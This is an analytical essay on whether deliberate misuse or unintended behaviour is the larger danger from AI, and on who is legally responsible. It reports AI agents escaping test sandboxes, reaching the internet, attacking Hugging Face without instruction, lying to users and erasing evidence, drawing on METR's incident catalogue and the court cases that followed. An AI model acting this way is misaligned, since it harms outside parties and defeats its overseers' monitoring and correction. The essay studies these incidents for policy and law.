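In 2024, users lost more time to malicious incidents than to system failures. Malicious incidents roughly doubled in 2025, but users lost far less time to them than to system failures. Whether attackers appear to be the main problem in 2025 therefore depends on whether one counts incidents or hours lost.

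Otmar Lendl of CERT.at, Austria's national computer emergency team, warned against both readings in *Incident Reporting* (2026). He compared the reversal to hospital statistics in which violence suddenly overtook accidents as a cause of emergency treatment. Nobody would publish those without checking whether one city was responsible or whether the hospitals had changed their forms. He thought the cause was probably NIS2, a newer EU cybersecurity directive that member states have brought into force at different times. In Austria's own data, voluntary reports involve malicious activity much more often than compulsory ones. A country that persuades its companies to report more may therefore seem to be under heavier attack. Readers can't tell from ENISA's published figures whether this happened, and Lendl concluded that the figures were not fit for making decisions.

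The hours are no more reliable. About half of the reports for the first quarter of 2026 seem to have no impact rating, so the figure for malice may be tiny partly because ratings are missing. The same data also contain plain errors, such as an average duration of almost 13 years for the 106 system failures of 2019.

### AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, classifies events by entity, intent and timing, using the same questions that the AI Risk Repository applies to risks described in writing. As of July 2026, it had labelled 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as other. Unintentional incidents made up 57% of the total, a larger share than in the Repository's lists, where intentional and unintentional risks are about equally common.

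"Intentional" has the Repository's wide meaning here, which includes harm that somebody expected but did not want. The "unintentional" category is just as broad, and most of the harm in it need not involve a program acting on its own. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides unintentional harm into AI failures, failures of human oversight and integration harm, which can arise from the way an organisation fits AI into its work. If a face-recognition program picks the wrong man and a police officer arrests him without checking, the officer's failure matters as much as the program's. The 560 incidents are therefore poor evidence about AI agents.

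Incident counts depend on what people notice and report. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Overview*, which classifies AI incidents by the purpose of the system involved, ranks the generation of deepfake videos first. A fake video of a politician is easy to recognise as an incident because it has a clear victim, a date and usually a newspaper article. It is harder to recognise an incident when a benefits program turns down slightly too many people, because there is no clear victim, date or article to point to.

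### Why the counts disagree

Deliberate harm makes up 8% of Europe's telecom incidents, about 90% of the breaches Verizon recorded and 42% of the classified AI incidents. All three figures could be accurate, because the records use different rules for what to include.

Suppose the hospital with the faulty scale has four bad events in one year. A gang copies the patient records, locks the database and demands money. A clerk secretly sells the politician's file. A bad update stops all drug orders for a day. Several children get overdoses because the scale weighs in pounds. A register of outages would list the gang's attack and the update, so half its entries would be deliberate. A register of data breaches would list the gang's attack and, if anyone discovered it, the clerk's sale, both deliberate. Neither register would include the overdoses, which may have done the most harm.

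ENISA's own publications differ in the same way. *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups* (2025) announces an analysis of 4,875 incidents in the year to June 2025, which used what ENISA called a more threat-centric approach. A search that begins with threats will mostly find attacks and seldom a bad software update.

Concealment distorts the counts further. If organisations notice nine out of ten outages but only three out of ten data thefts, then 100 of each will produce 90 recorded outages and 30 recorded thefts. But some attackers have to reveal themselves. Verizon found ransomware in 48% of breaches, and a gang that wants a ransom must tell its victim about the attack, whereas a spy has every reason to hide it. The breach figures therefore probably overstate extortion relative to espionage, even if they understate deliberate harm as a whole.

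Incident registers seldom record slow harms, because these harms have no starting date and each instance is too small to investigate. Nobody files a report when two pricing programs keep petrol a few pence too expensive, or when a patrol forecast repeatedly sends police back to the same streets. Interaction harm is often slow, so incident counts probably miss a larger share of it than of sudden failures.

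A record can also list an event under the wrong cause. For years the Post Office recorded false shortfalls produced by its Horizon software as theft or false accounting by branch managers. A researcher counting those cases in 2005 would have found hundreds of deliberate crimes and hardly any software failures.

### Agents that knew they were overstepping

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases in which an AI agent acted clearly against its user's intention. METR began the collection for a risk report covering February and March 2026 and adds new cases as it finds them.

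METR scores each case on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted. Deception is what it did to avoid detection or hide the evidence. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) gives breaking out of a closed test environment and using exploits to reach the internet as examples of overreach. Its examples of deception include lying to users and erasing evidence. Of the 44 cases, 25 involve both.

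The catalogue can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody has counted the tasks on which they behaved properly. It also depends on developers and users disclosing what they found. Because the catalogue covers only agents that "knowingly" crossed a boundary, METR needs some sign that the agent recognised the boundary, which often comes from the agent's written reasoning. An agent that crossed the same boundary and did the same harm might not qualify if it wrote nothing revealing.

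Any comparison with human hackers also depends on what counts as one incident. In July 2026 about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which could reasonably be counted as one incident or as 700. The 44 cases do show that agents knowingly overstep in more than a few isolated experiments, and that in the known cases they often try to conceal it.

### People as the main danger

Incident counts do not show how bad either kind of harm could become, so arguments about severity have to rely on history and on reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. Historically, misuse looks like the larger danger so far, because the deadliest uses of information systems that historians have documented were deliberate, as when the organisers of genocide in Rwanda used the population register to plan killings. Unintended failures have also killed people. Flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX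 contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, far fewer than died in Rwanda. This comparison is a poor guide to the danger from AI agents, however, because until recently no system could pursue a goal for days with its own tools.

In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made the best-known statement that people are the real danger. They had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. They were replying to an open letter, signed by more than a thousand people, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, partly from fear that nonhuman minds might replace humanity. They said harms from AI are already here and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They named the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread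 of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. In their view, talk of powerful digital minds distracted people from these harms and shifted responsibility from builders to the systems they built.

Their statement contains two claims. The much stronger one is that harm follows from what people do, which is hard to dispute and fits the 2026 incidents well. But "the acts of people" covers more than what people intend. A company that releases a careless product has acted, even if it wanted no harm, so someone who thinks unintended behaviour is the larger danger can still accept this claim. The weaker claim is that autonomous behaviour is a distraction. In 2023 there was little evidence against this from outside a laboratory. Since then, hundreds of agents have attacked a company without being told to, which is a good reason to study the agents' behaviour as well as their owners.

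Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave a fuller argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, roughly as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods even after the methods work. They discuss accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment and systemic risks such as inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of these. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, the systemic risks matter much more, and that those risks come from people and organisations using AI to pursue their own interests.

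Their main reason for doubting catastrophic misalignment is that an AI so literal that it would wreck an economy to make more paper clips would fail at smaller jobs first, and its owners would then refuse to trust it with larger ones. People can also control a system they do not fully trust by monitoring it, limiting its permissions and installing automatic cut-offs.

The filter works only if the small jobs take place somewhere safe and somebody acts on the failures. Neither condition held in the Hugging Face attack. The agents escaped during a test of their capabilities, and staff had seen warning signs for weeks. But the controls that failed were ordinary ones of the sort Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and better monitoring and a properly closed network might well have prevented the attack. The incident is therefore stronger evidence that companies can't be relied on to take ordinary precautions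 than that such precautions would be inadequate. That is a serious problem for the argument, because it was meant to describe how organisations will behave.

Calling a risk "speculative" means that nobody has a good basis for estimating its probability, which could turn out to be high. In a September 2025 guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that by "normal" they did not mean mundane or predictable.

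### Harm without a willing culprit

People who worry more about autonomous behaviour often point out that misuse needs somebody willing to do it. Krueger's remark that almost nobody wants to destroy the world is a version of this point. An unintended failure could happen even to a developer who wishes everyone well.

The danger from intended misuse depends on how many people can use the system. As an invented example, suppose that one person in 100,000 would cause mass deaths if they could, and that each such person has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding with the system's help. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance of an equally bad unintended failure.

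| Who has access | Expected number of willing culprits | Expected deliberate disasters | Expected unintended disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 employees | 0.02 | 0.00002 | 0.05 |
| 100 million users | 1,000 | 1 | 0.05 |

When only employees have access, the unintended failure is 2,500 times as likely as deliberate misuse to cause a disaster. After a public release, the expected number of deliberate disasters is 20 times that of unintended ones. The second result depends heavily on the culprits' chance of success, which evidence about uplift would help estimate. The 2025 laboratory trial could not distinguish the uplift for novices from zero. If the system did not help them, it would not be the cause of most of those disasters. The 5% figure is even less certain, since no one has observed a failure on that scale.

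The argument also covers only harms that almost nobody wants, such as human extinction. But many people have wanted to rule a country, silence their critics or get rich at other people's expense. Someone who already runs a government or an AI company may need only one system to cause such harm.

A deliberate attacker has a further advantage because he is trying to cause harm. A failing program may damage something vital, but it may just as easily waste its effort, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. With the same access, an intruder will usually do more damage than a malfunctioning program.

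There is less evidence than the argument implies that unintended failures happen to careful developers. In the best-documented cases, the developers had overlooked alarms or misconfigured a test. The agent that wrote scripts to copy outgoing email is a better example, because OpenAI suspects that a safety measure caused the behaviour.

### Exploits that nobody notices

Another reason to fear unintended behaviour is that it may continue for a long time undetected. Schneier (2021), in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, predicted that AI would find and exploit weaknesses in social, economic and political systems with unprecedented speed, scale and scope. Somebody could give an AI a country's tax laws and tell it to find profitable loopholes, or an AI with some other task could exploit a loophole without being asked. Schneier considered the second case more dangerous because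 people might never find out.

When somebody orders a harmful act, at least one person knows about it. She may confess, boast or fall out with her partners, and investigators can trace the money to her. When a system exploits a loophole without being asked, everyone may be pleased with the results and see no reason to investigate. Late detection also increases the damage. A loophole that costs the public £1 million a month costs £3 million if auditors find it after three months and £120 million if they find it after ten years.

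Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports Schneier. Although its models' break-ins were not subtle, the company found them only when it reviewed its own records.

Volkswagen's deception is a fair counterexample, since the people who planned it kept it secret for years. A program that finds a loophole by accident has no reason to hide what it did, so an auditor who checks may find an accurate log. This used to make unintended harm substantially easier to uncover. METR's 25 cases of combined overreach and deception weaken that advantage, because an agent that conceals its actions can be as hard to catch as a dishonest employee, and it has no human accomplice who could expose it.

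Schneier's argument is limited as evidence because nobody can count exploits that nobody has noticed. The absence of recorded cases is consistent with thousands of hidden exploits or with none. A company could reduce the uncertainty by having people thoroughly examine every task in a random sample of completed tasks. If they checked 300 tasks and found no hidden exploit, the true rate would probably be below 1%, though that could still mean thousands of exploits among a million tasks. This estimate also assumes that the examiners would recognise any exploit in the tasks they checked.

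### Losing influence without an enemy

A third position is that the largest danger requires neither malicious people nor AI that defies instructions. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Krueger and four co-authors argued that people could lose control of their future through a long series of sensible decisions to hand tasks to AI because it does them better and more cheaply.

One argument starts from the reasons institutions serve people. Some are explicit, such as elections and consumers' freedom to shop elsewhere. Others come from dependence, since companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a culture needs people to make and enjoy it. If AI takes over most of this work, institutions can prosper without most people and have less reason to serve them.

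A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong interest in healthy, educated citizens who are willing to work. If AI companies later supply 90% of its revenue, it loses much less revenue by neglecting those citizens. Voters can still object, but they can no longer back their objection with a strike, and they may get their news and political advice from AI systems that companies have designed to keep their attention. Kulveit and colleagues thought that weakness in one institution would spread to the others, because people normally use the state to restrain the economy and their economic importance to restrain the state. They thought the result could be permanent and as bad as human extinction.

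Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described the same loss of dependence on people as an opportunity for a few plotters to seize power. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the danger requires no plotters. A company that keeps its human staff on principle loses business to rivals that replace theirs, so its refusal changes little. The danger is therefore structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test.

The evidence is mostly historical analogy. Governments that live on oil revenue have often been less answerable to their citizens than governments that live on taxes. Norway is an exception. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it has since put much of the income into a public fund. The analogy suggests that such revenue tends to make governments less answerable, but that institutions can resist this if they are strong before the money arrives. It provides little support for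 the claim that the loss would be permanent.

Another objection is that AI systems that faithfully serve their users could warn them about what is happening and help them organise. This would help, but it would not remove the pressure to compete. Many people have understood for decades how climate change works without being able to stop it. The argument also assumes that AI will become able to replace nearly all human work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect any such change to be slow, which would give institutions more time to adapt. On both pairs of arguments, though, a world with no spectacular AI accident could still go badly wrong.

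### What AI researchers expect

In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. These five drew the most concern.

| Scenario | "Substantial" or "extreme" concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| People manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
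| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

Most of these scenarios involve people using AI for harmful purposes. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals was also on the list but did not reach the top five.

Concern about a scenario reflects both its likelihood and its severity, and the researchers answered differently when Grace and colleagues asked only about the worst outcomes. The median respondent put the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5%. Another group, asked about the same outcomes but only as a result of people being unable to control AI, gave a median of 10%. Loss of control is just one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it cannot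 be more likely than all the ways combined. Mentioning a particular cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

The survey is therefore better evidence of what researchers worry about than of how likely those outcomes are. Their expertise in building AI does not make them good at forecasting its effects on society, and only about 15% of those invited took part. They also answered almost three years before agents broke into Hugging Face, and few of them had then seen an AI system work unsupervised for more than a few minutes.

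## Who is held responsible

A court has to decide who pays for an injury, even if researchers leave open whether intended misuse or unintended harm is the larger danger. The choice is usually easy if someone meant the harm. Otherwise, the court needs another reason to pick a defendant, and philosophers have disagreed for two decades about whether there always is such a reason.

### Whether anyone is to blame

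In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would cause harm for which nobody could fairly be blamed.

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which means that she knows the relevant facts and can choose to act differently.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict everything it will do.
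3. Neither of them therefore has enough control over some of its actions.
4. The machine cannot bear responsibility itself.
5. So nobody is responsible for those actions.

Matthias thought society would have to either give up machines that learn during use, which he considered unrealistic, or live with the responsibility gap. Most of today's language models don't learn during use, because their developers fix the internal settings before release. But the developers can't predict everything these models will do, so his argument still applies.

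The weak point of Matthias's argument is its first premise, because people are often responsible for a risk without foreseeing the particular harm. A man who fires a gun over a crowded square is responsible for the risk even though he cannot know whom the bullet will hit. Similarly, the ministry could have expected an agent scored on closing disputes to look for quick ways of closing them, even if it could not have known which ones the agent would close unread. The argument is more convincing when nobody had reason to expect that kind of behaviour, as when researchers first trained a model on insecure code and found it recommending that AI enslave humans.

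Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) describes the problem of "many hands", a phrase from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. When many people each control a small part of what goes wrong, each can blame the others. For example, between 1985 and 1987 a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. Its programmers had made errors, its designers had removed mechanical safeguards that earlier models had, and its manufacturer was slow to believe reports of overdoses. Nissenbaum thought other habits made it harder to hold anyone responsible, such as accepting bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software while disclaiming liability for it. She recommended clearer standards of care and, for some software, strict liability, which requires no proof that anyone was careless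 or intended the harm.

In practice, organisations often find someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents in highly automated systems, including Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. She found that the nearest human operator tends to absorb the blame, even with limited control over the system. On flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude. Much of the blame then fell on the pilots. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, except that the operator takes the damage to protect the technology instead of the driver.

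Her cases are too few to show how often this happens, but the fatal Uber crash of 2018 fits the pattern. One Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging the company, and another charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone, but she was also the last safeguard left after engineers had switched off the emergency brake. Horizon's branch managers were blamed too, though many of them had made no mistake.

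In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denied that there was a gap. He argued that holding someone responsible can mean judging what an act shows about the person's character, asking for the person's reasons, or imposing a penalty. A ministry's officials can explain why they chose the agent even if they could not have predicted its actions. Tigard thought people could also hold the machine responsible in some of these ways, by asking it for an explanation or correcting it. That part of his reply is weaker, since a model's explanation may not match what produced its behaviour, and correcting a program does not compensate the people it harmed.

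Peter Königs asked in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022) when a responsibility gap is supposed to arise, since people who knowingly take risks with unpredictable tools are normally responsible for the results. He also asked why a gap would matter. If the worry is that developers will become careless, the law can make them pay for harm whether or not they deserve blame. This would compensate victims and give developers a reason to be careful, but some victims also want punishment. John Danaher had warned in 2016 that if nobody deserves punishment, the public may look for a scapegoat, which is how the operators Elish describes are harmed.

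### What an injured party has to prove

Courts have several ways to make someone pay for harm, and only some require fault. The table describes how each works in the United States.

| Route | What the injured party must prove | The difficulty when a program acts unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional wrong | Someone wanted the harm or was practically certain of it | Usually nobody was |
| Negligence | The defendant took less than reasonable care, and this caused the harm | Few agreed standards exist, and the defendant holds the records |
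| Employer's liability | An employee committed a wrong in the course of the job | A program is not an employee |
| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the harm | Courts have often treated software as a service, and a company may never have sold the model |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | An activity on a short list caused the harm | A court or legislature must first add AI to the list |

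Civil courts define intent more broadly than the *Model Penal Code* defines purpose. If someone acts knowing that a result is substantially certain, the courts treat her as if she had wanted it. The benefits director who read the forecast therefore intended the loss of benefits under the civil definition, although she did not act purposely under the Code.

For negligence, the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

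*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company wants to test an agent, and that a break-in would cost outsiders $50 million. Live monitoring costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a break-in from 10% to 4%. It therefore prevents 0.06 × $50 million = $3 million of expected harm, and a company that leaves it out is negligent.

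Even if the company installs the monitoring, outsiders still face an expected loss of 0.04 × $50 million = $2 million. Under negligence law they bear that loss themselves, because the company took reasonable care. If the test is worth $2.5 million to the company, it will pay $1 million for the monitoring, run the test and keep $1.5 million, even though the total expected cost to the company and outsiders is $3 million. Under strict liability the company would have to count the outsiders' $2 million too, and would cancel the test. Strict liability therefore affects whether a company does something dangerous, as well as how carefully it does it.

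### Intent and effect in discrimination law

American discrimination law has dealt with unintended harm for longer than most fields. It distinguishes disparate treatment, in which an employer treats people differently because of race, sex or another protected trait, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking rule excludes far more of one group than another.

The Supreme Court accepted the second kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The power company required a high school diploma for its better jobs, and in North Carolina 34% of white men had one, compared with 12% of Black men. The company had not shown that the diploma was related to the work. The Court held that good intentions did not make the rule lawful, because Congress had aimed the law at consequences as well as motives.

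Congress wrote the disparate impact test into employment law in 1991. A worker first identifies a practice that causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer shows this, the worker can win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt. If a hiring program passes 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the worker does not have to prove that its programmers intended to discriminate. In 2024, a federal judge let disparate impact claims proceed against Workday, which sells hiring software, but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination.

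The Constitution protects people less than ordinary civil law does, because knowledge that counts as intent in an ordinary civil case does not count as intent to discriminate. *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a Massachusetts law that gave veterans such a strong preference for state jobs that few women could get the best ones. The state knew this, but the Court required proof that it had chosen the policy at least partly because of its effect on women, and not merely in spite of it. If the benefits director's forecast had shown that nearly everyone she cut off belonged to one ethnic group, her decision would probably survive that test.

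The federal government has stopped using much of disparate-impact law. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give disparate-impact cases as little priority as possible, and the agency that enforces employment law decided to close its pending ones that September. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact test from its rules for organisations that receive its funding. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already stopped private individuals from suing under such rules, so little disparate-impact protection remains under them. Workers can still bring their own cases under the 1991 law, which a president cannot repeal by order.

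### Judging a program that has no intentions

The law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose extending the same approach to AI. They worry that a company could escape any rule that requires intent by replacing an employee with a program. They suggest two remedies that courts already use for people and companies. A court can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can ignore intent and ask whether the people who designed, trained and used the program took reasonable care.

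Under American defamation law, a public figure who sues over a false statement must prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A chatbot that invents a politician's criminal record has no such state of mind, so Ayres and Balkin would treat it as a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. The court would instead ask whether its makers chose their training material carefully, tested the model and filtered out likely falsehoods.

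The proposal holds the makers of a program to a stricter rule than a human speaker. Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers a human speaker's state of mind largely to protect liberty, since people who fear a lawsuit over an honest mistake may keep quiet. A program has no liberty to lose and cannot be frightened. But its makers might fear lawsuits and block every question about public figures. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not excuse a human defamer just because listeners wanted to hear him.

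Their presumption of intent covers only foreseeable consequences, so it does little to address the harms that troubled Matthias. If no reasonable developer could have expected a behaviour, neither of their remedies makes anyone liable for it, unless the law already imposes strict liability on people who do the same thing.

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that it is a mistake to dismiss machine intent simply because machines have no minds. In their view, the law has always used intent to decide who is bound, who is blameworthy and who must take more care. In a 1954 Virginia case, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. American statutes already let programs make contracts that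 no human has read, and the decision to use the program supplies the intent.

A court could treat a program's act as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute the act to the people or company behind it. Gervais and Nay insist that this would not make the program a legal person. They separate its legal status from who is responsible for what it does.

The two proposals could lead to different results for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Ayres and Balkin would ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care. Gervais and Nay's approach would let a court consider that many agents carried on after describing the attack as outside their task, which looks intentional from the outside. Attributing that intent to OpenAI may be fair if the purpose is to pay for repairs. It is harder to defend in a criminal trial, because a conviction is a judgment that the defendant did wrong. Gervais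 and Nay also warn against turning criminal blame into strict liability.

### The word "intentionally"

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, applies to whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread from computer to computer. It copied itself faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. In an early case under the Act, an appeals court held in 1991 that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage.

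That ruling helps when an intended break-in causes unintended damage. At OpenAI, though, nobody intended the break-in itself. KQED described the models as having been told to hack but not to leave the building. Within weeks, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company could be liable under the Act for a break-in by an autonomous agent.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he says the company would have to be "at least reckless", which he explains as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. Under the *Model Penal Code*, that would be knowledge. Its standard for recklessness is lower, so recklessness would be easier to prove against a company that had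 seen agents reach the internet in May. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July alarm did not understand what the messages meant, in which case they may have been negligent but not reckless.

The first appeal ruling on AI agents under the Act came on 4 August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can look for products on Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store and won an injunction in March. According to the National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions, and only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

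The appeals court lifted the injunction because, on those facts, the user was accessing Amazon's computers and Perplexity was not. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the judges read "whoever" to mean a person, not an AI tool. They also applied the rule that courts should read unclear criminal laws narrowly, since Amazon's interpretation might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

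At the hearing, one of the judges asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", Stockopedia reported. The court avoided the question in its ruling. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in the case, quotes the court's conclusion that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", which made the assistant's intent irrelevant.

If OpenAI's agents are also tools, OpenAI was the one using them, since they ran in its own test and no outside customer had sent them anywhere. It would then be fairly easy to say that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's servers, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that it did so intentionally. The ruling offers little guidance on intent, because the Perplexity user wanted the assistant to visit Amazon. The court also limited its decision to the facts before it.

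The ruling stood after a further challenge in September, but the case continued (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). In November a judge suggested that a claim about what Perplexity's own employees had done might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December a judge had narrowed Amazon's amended suit but let its claims about iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

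### Who would pay for the break-in

A civil case over the hack of Hugging Face would be easier to win than a prosecution, though not simple. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil compares the AI agent to a human employee. If an OpenAI employee had broken in to cheat on an internal exercise, the company would owe damages, however carefully it had hired and trained him. Because an AI agent is not an employee, Hugging Face would have to prove that people at OpenAI were negligent.

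Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, also considers what would happen if the law treated agents like employees. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who breaks a customer's arm while working the door too roughly, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents were like the first bouncer because they were pursuing the score OpenAI had set as their goal. An agent that had acquired its own goal in training, the kind people fear most, would be more like the second bouncer, and the company might not be liable as its employer.

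Weil would prefer strict liability for developing the most advanced AI. American courts already impose it on people who blast with explosives or keep wild animals, because those activities stay dangerous even when people are careful. He thought the break-in illustrated the point. OpenAI had trained its models to follow rules against such conduct and had tested them in an isolated environment, but they still got out.

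Weil wrote in the days after OpenAI's first disclosure, before the company and outside investigators described the earlier warnings. Those warnings, and the decision to resume testing after them, make a negligence claim look much stronger than it did to him. They also make the break-in a weaker example of harm that careful people could not have prevented. His general argument does not depend on this case, because a more careful company could still have an accident.

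Strict liability can also discourage worthwhile tests when other developers receive much of the benefit. Suppose the test that the company cancelled in the earlier example would also have taught other developers how to contain their agents, a benefit worth $1 million to them. The test would then have had a net benefit of $500,000, but the company would still cancel it because the $1 million would go to others. Tests of dangerous abilities often benefit others in this way. A legislature could pay for them or limit liability for tests that meet a strict standard, though limiting liability would bring back disputes about reasonable care.

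A company also cannot pay for damage that exceeds its worth. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a test with a one in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected payment is $5 million. Weil recommends compulsory insurance, starting when a company first uses a model internally. For risks too large to insure, he wants courts to award punitive damages in smaller cases, in proportion to the disaster that might have happened.

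If the same test has a one in 100 chance of a minor break-in that does $10 million of damage, a court would have to award an extra $9.5 billion in punitive damages for each minor break-in to make up the missing $95 million. That is 950 times the harm, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten times the harm or more will seldom be constitutional. The court would also need to estimate the chance of disaster, which nobody can yet measure.

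Hugging Face has not tested any of these arguments. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that companies whose mistakes lead to cyberattacks should be accountable, but that Hugging Face would not sue for now. Calo expects later plaintiffs to find it easier, because a developer can hardly call such an attack unforeseeable once one has happened.

### The states' case against OpenAI

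State governments acted instead. On 3 August, fifteen of them demanded information from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Alabama, one of the fifteen, issued a subpoena later that month. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued on 16 November.

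California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices. Neither claim requires proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in. However, Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, quotes Bonta as saying that the company knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight and misled the public about it. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". In a public statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he attributed it to a company culture that put growth and speed before safety.

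The complaint also describes an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that an agent escaped during training and reached an outside chatbot, and that the run continued for two hours after OpenAI's systems detected this. If the state can prove it, the episode would be good evidence of carelessness, because the company could no longer say it had never seen such behaviour.

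OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It may be fair to object to being singled out, but the objection does not help OpenAI show that the attack was unforeseeable.

California is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size, so the other demands matter more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and to make it give up profits from the risky practices. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, but over harm to ChatGPT users.

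### Laws written for AI

Legislatures have begun to settle some of these questions in advance, and they disagree about intent.

| Law | Status | Role of intent |
|---|---|---|
| California's Assembly Bill 316 | In force since January 2026 | A defendant cannot escape by saying that the AI acted autonomously |
| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | In force since January 2026 | The state must prove intent for most of the banned uses |
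| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from 9 December 2026 | None, since the injured person proves a defect |
| US AI Agent Accountability Act | A bill, announced in October 2026 | Operators must act knowingly, but developers need only have had reason to know |

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They keep every other defence, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If Hugging Face sued in California, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that its agents acted autonomously, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what they would do, which is often the most important argument in cases of emergent harm. Defendants therefore cannot use Matthias's conclusion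 as a defence, but they can still use most of his reasoning.

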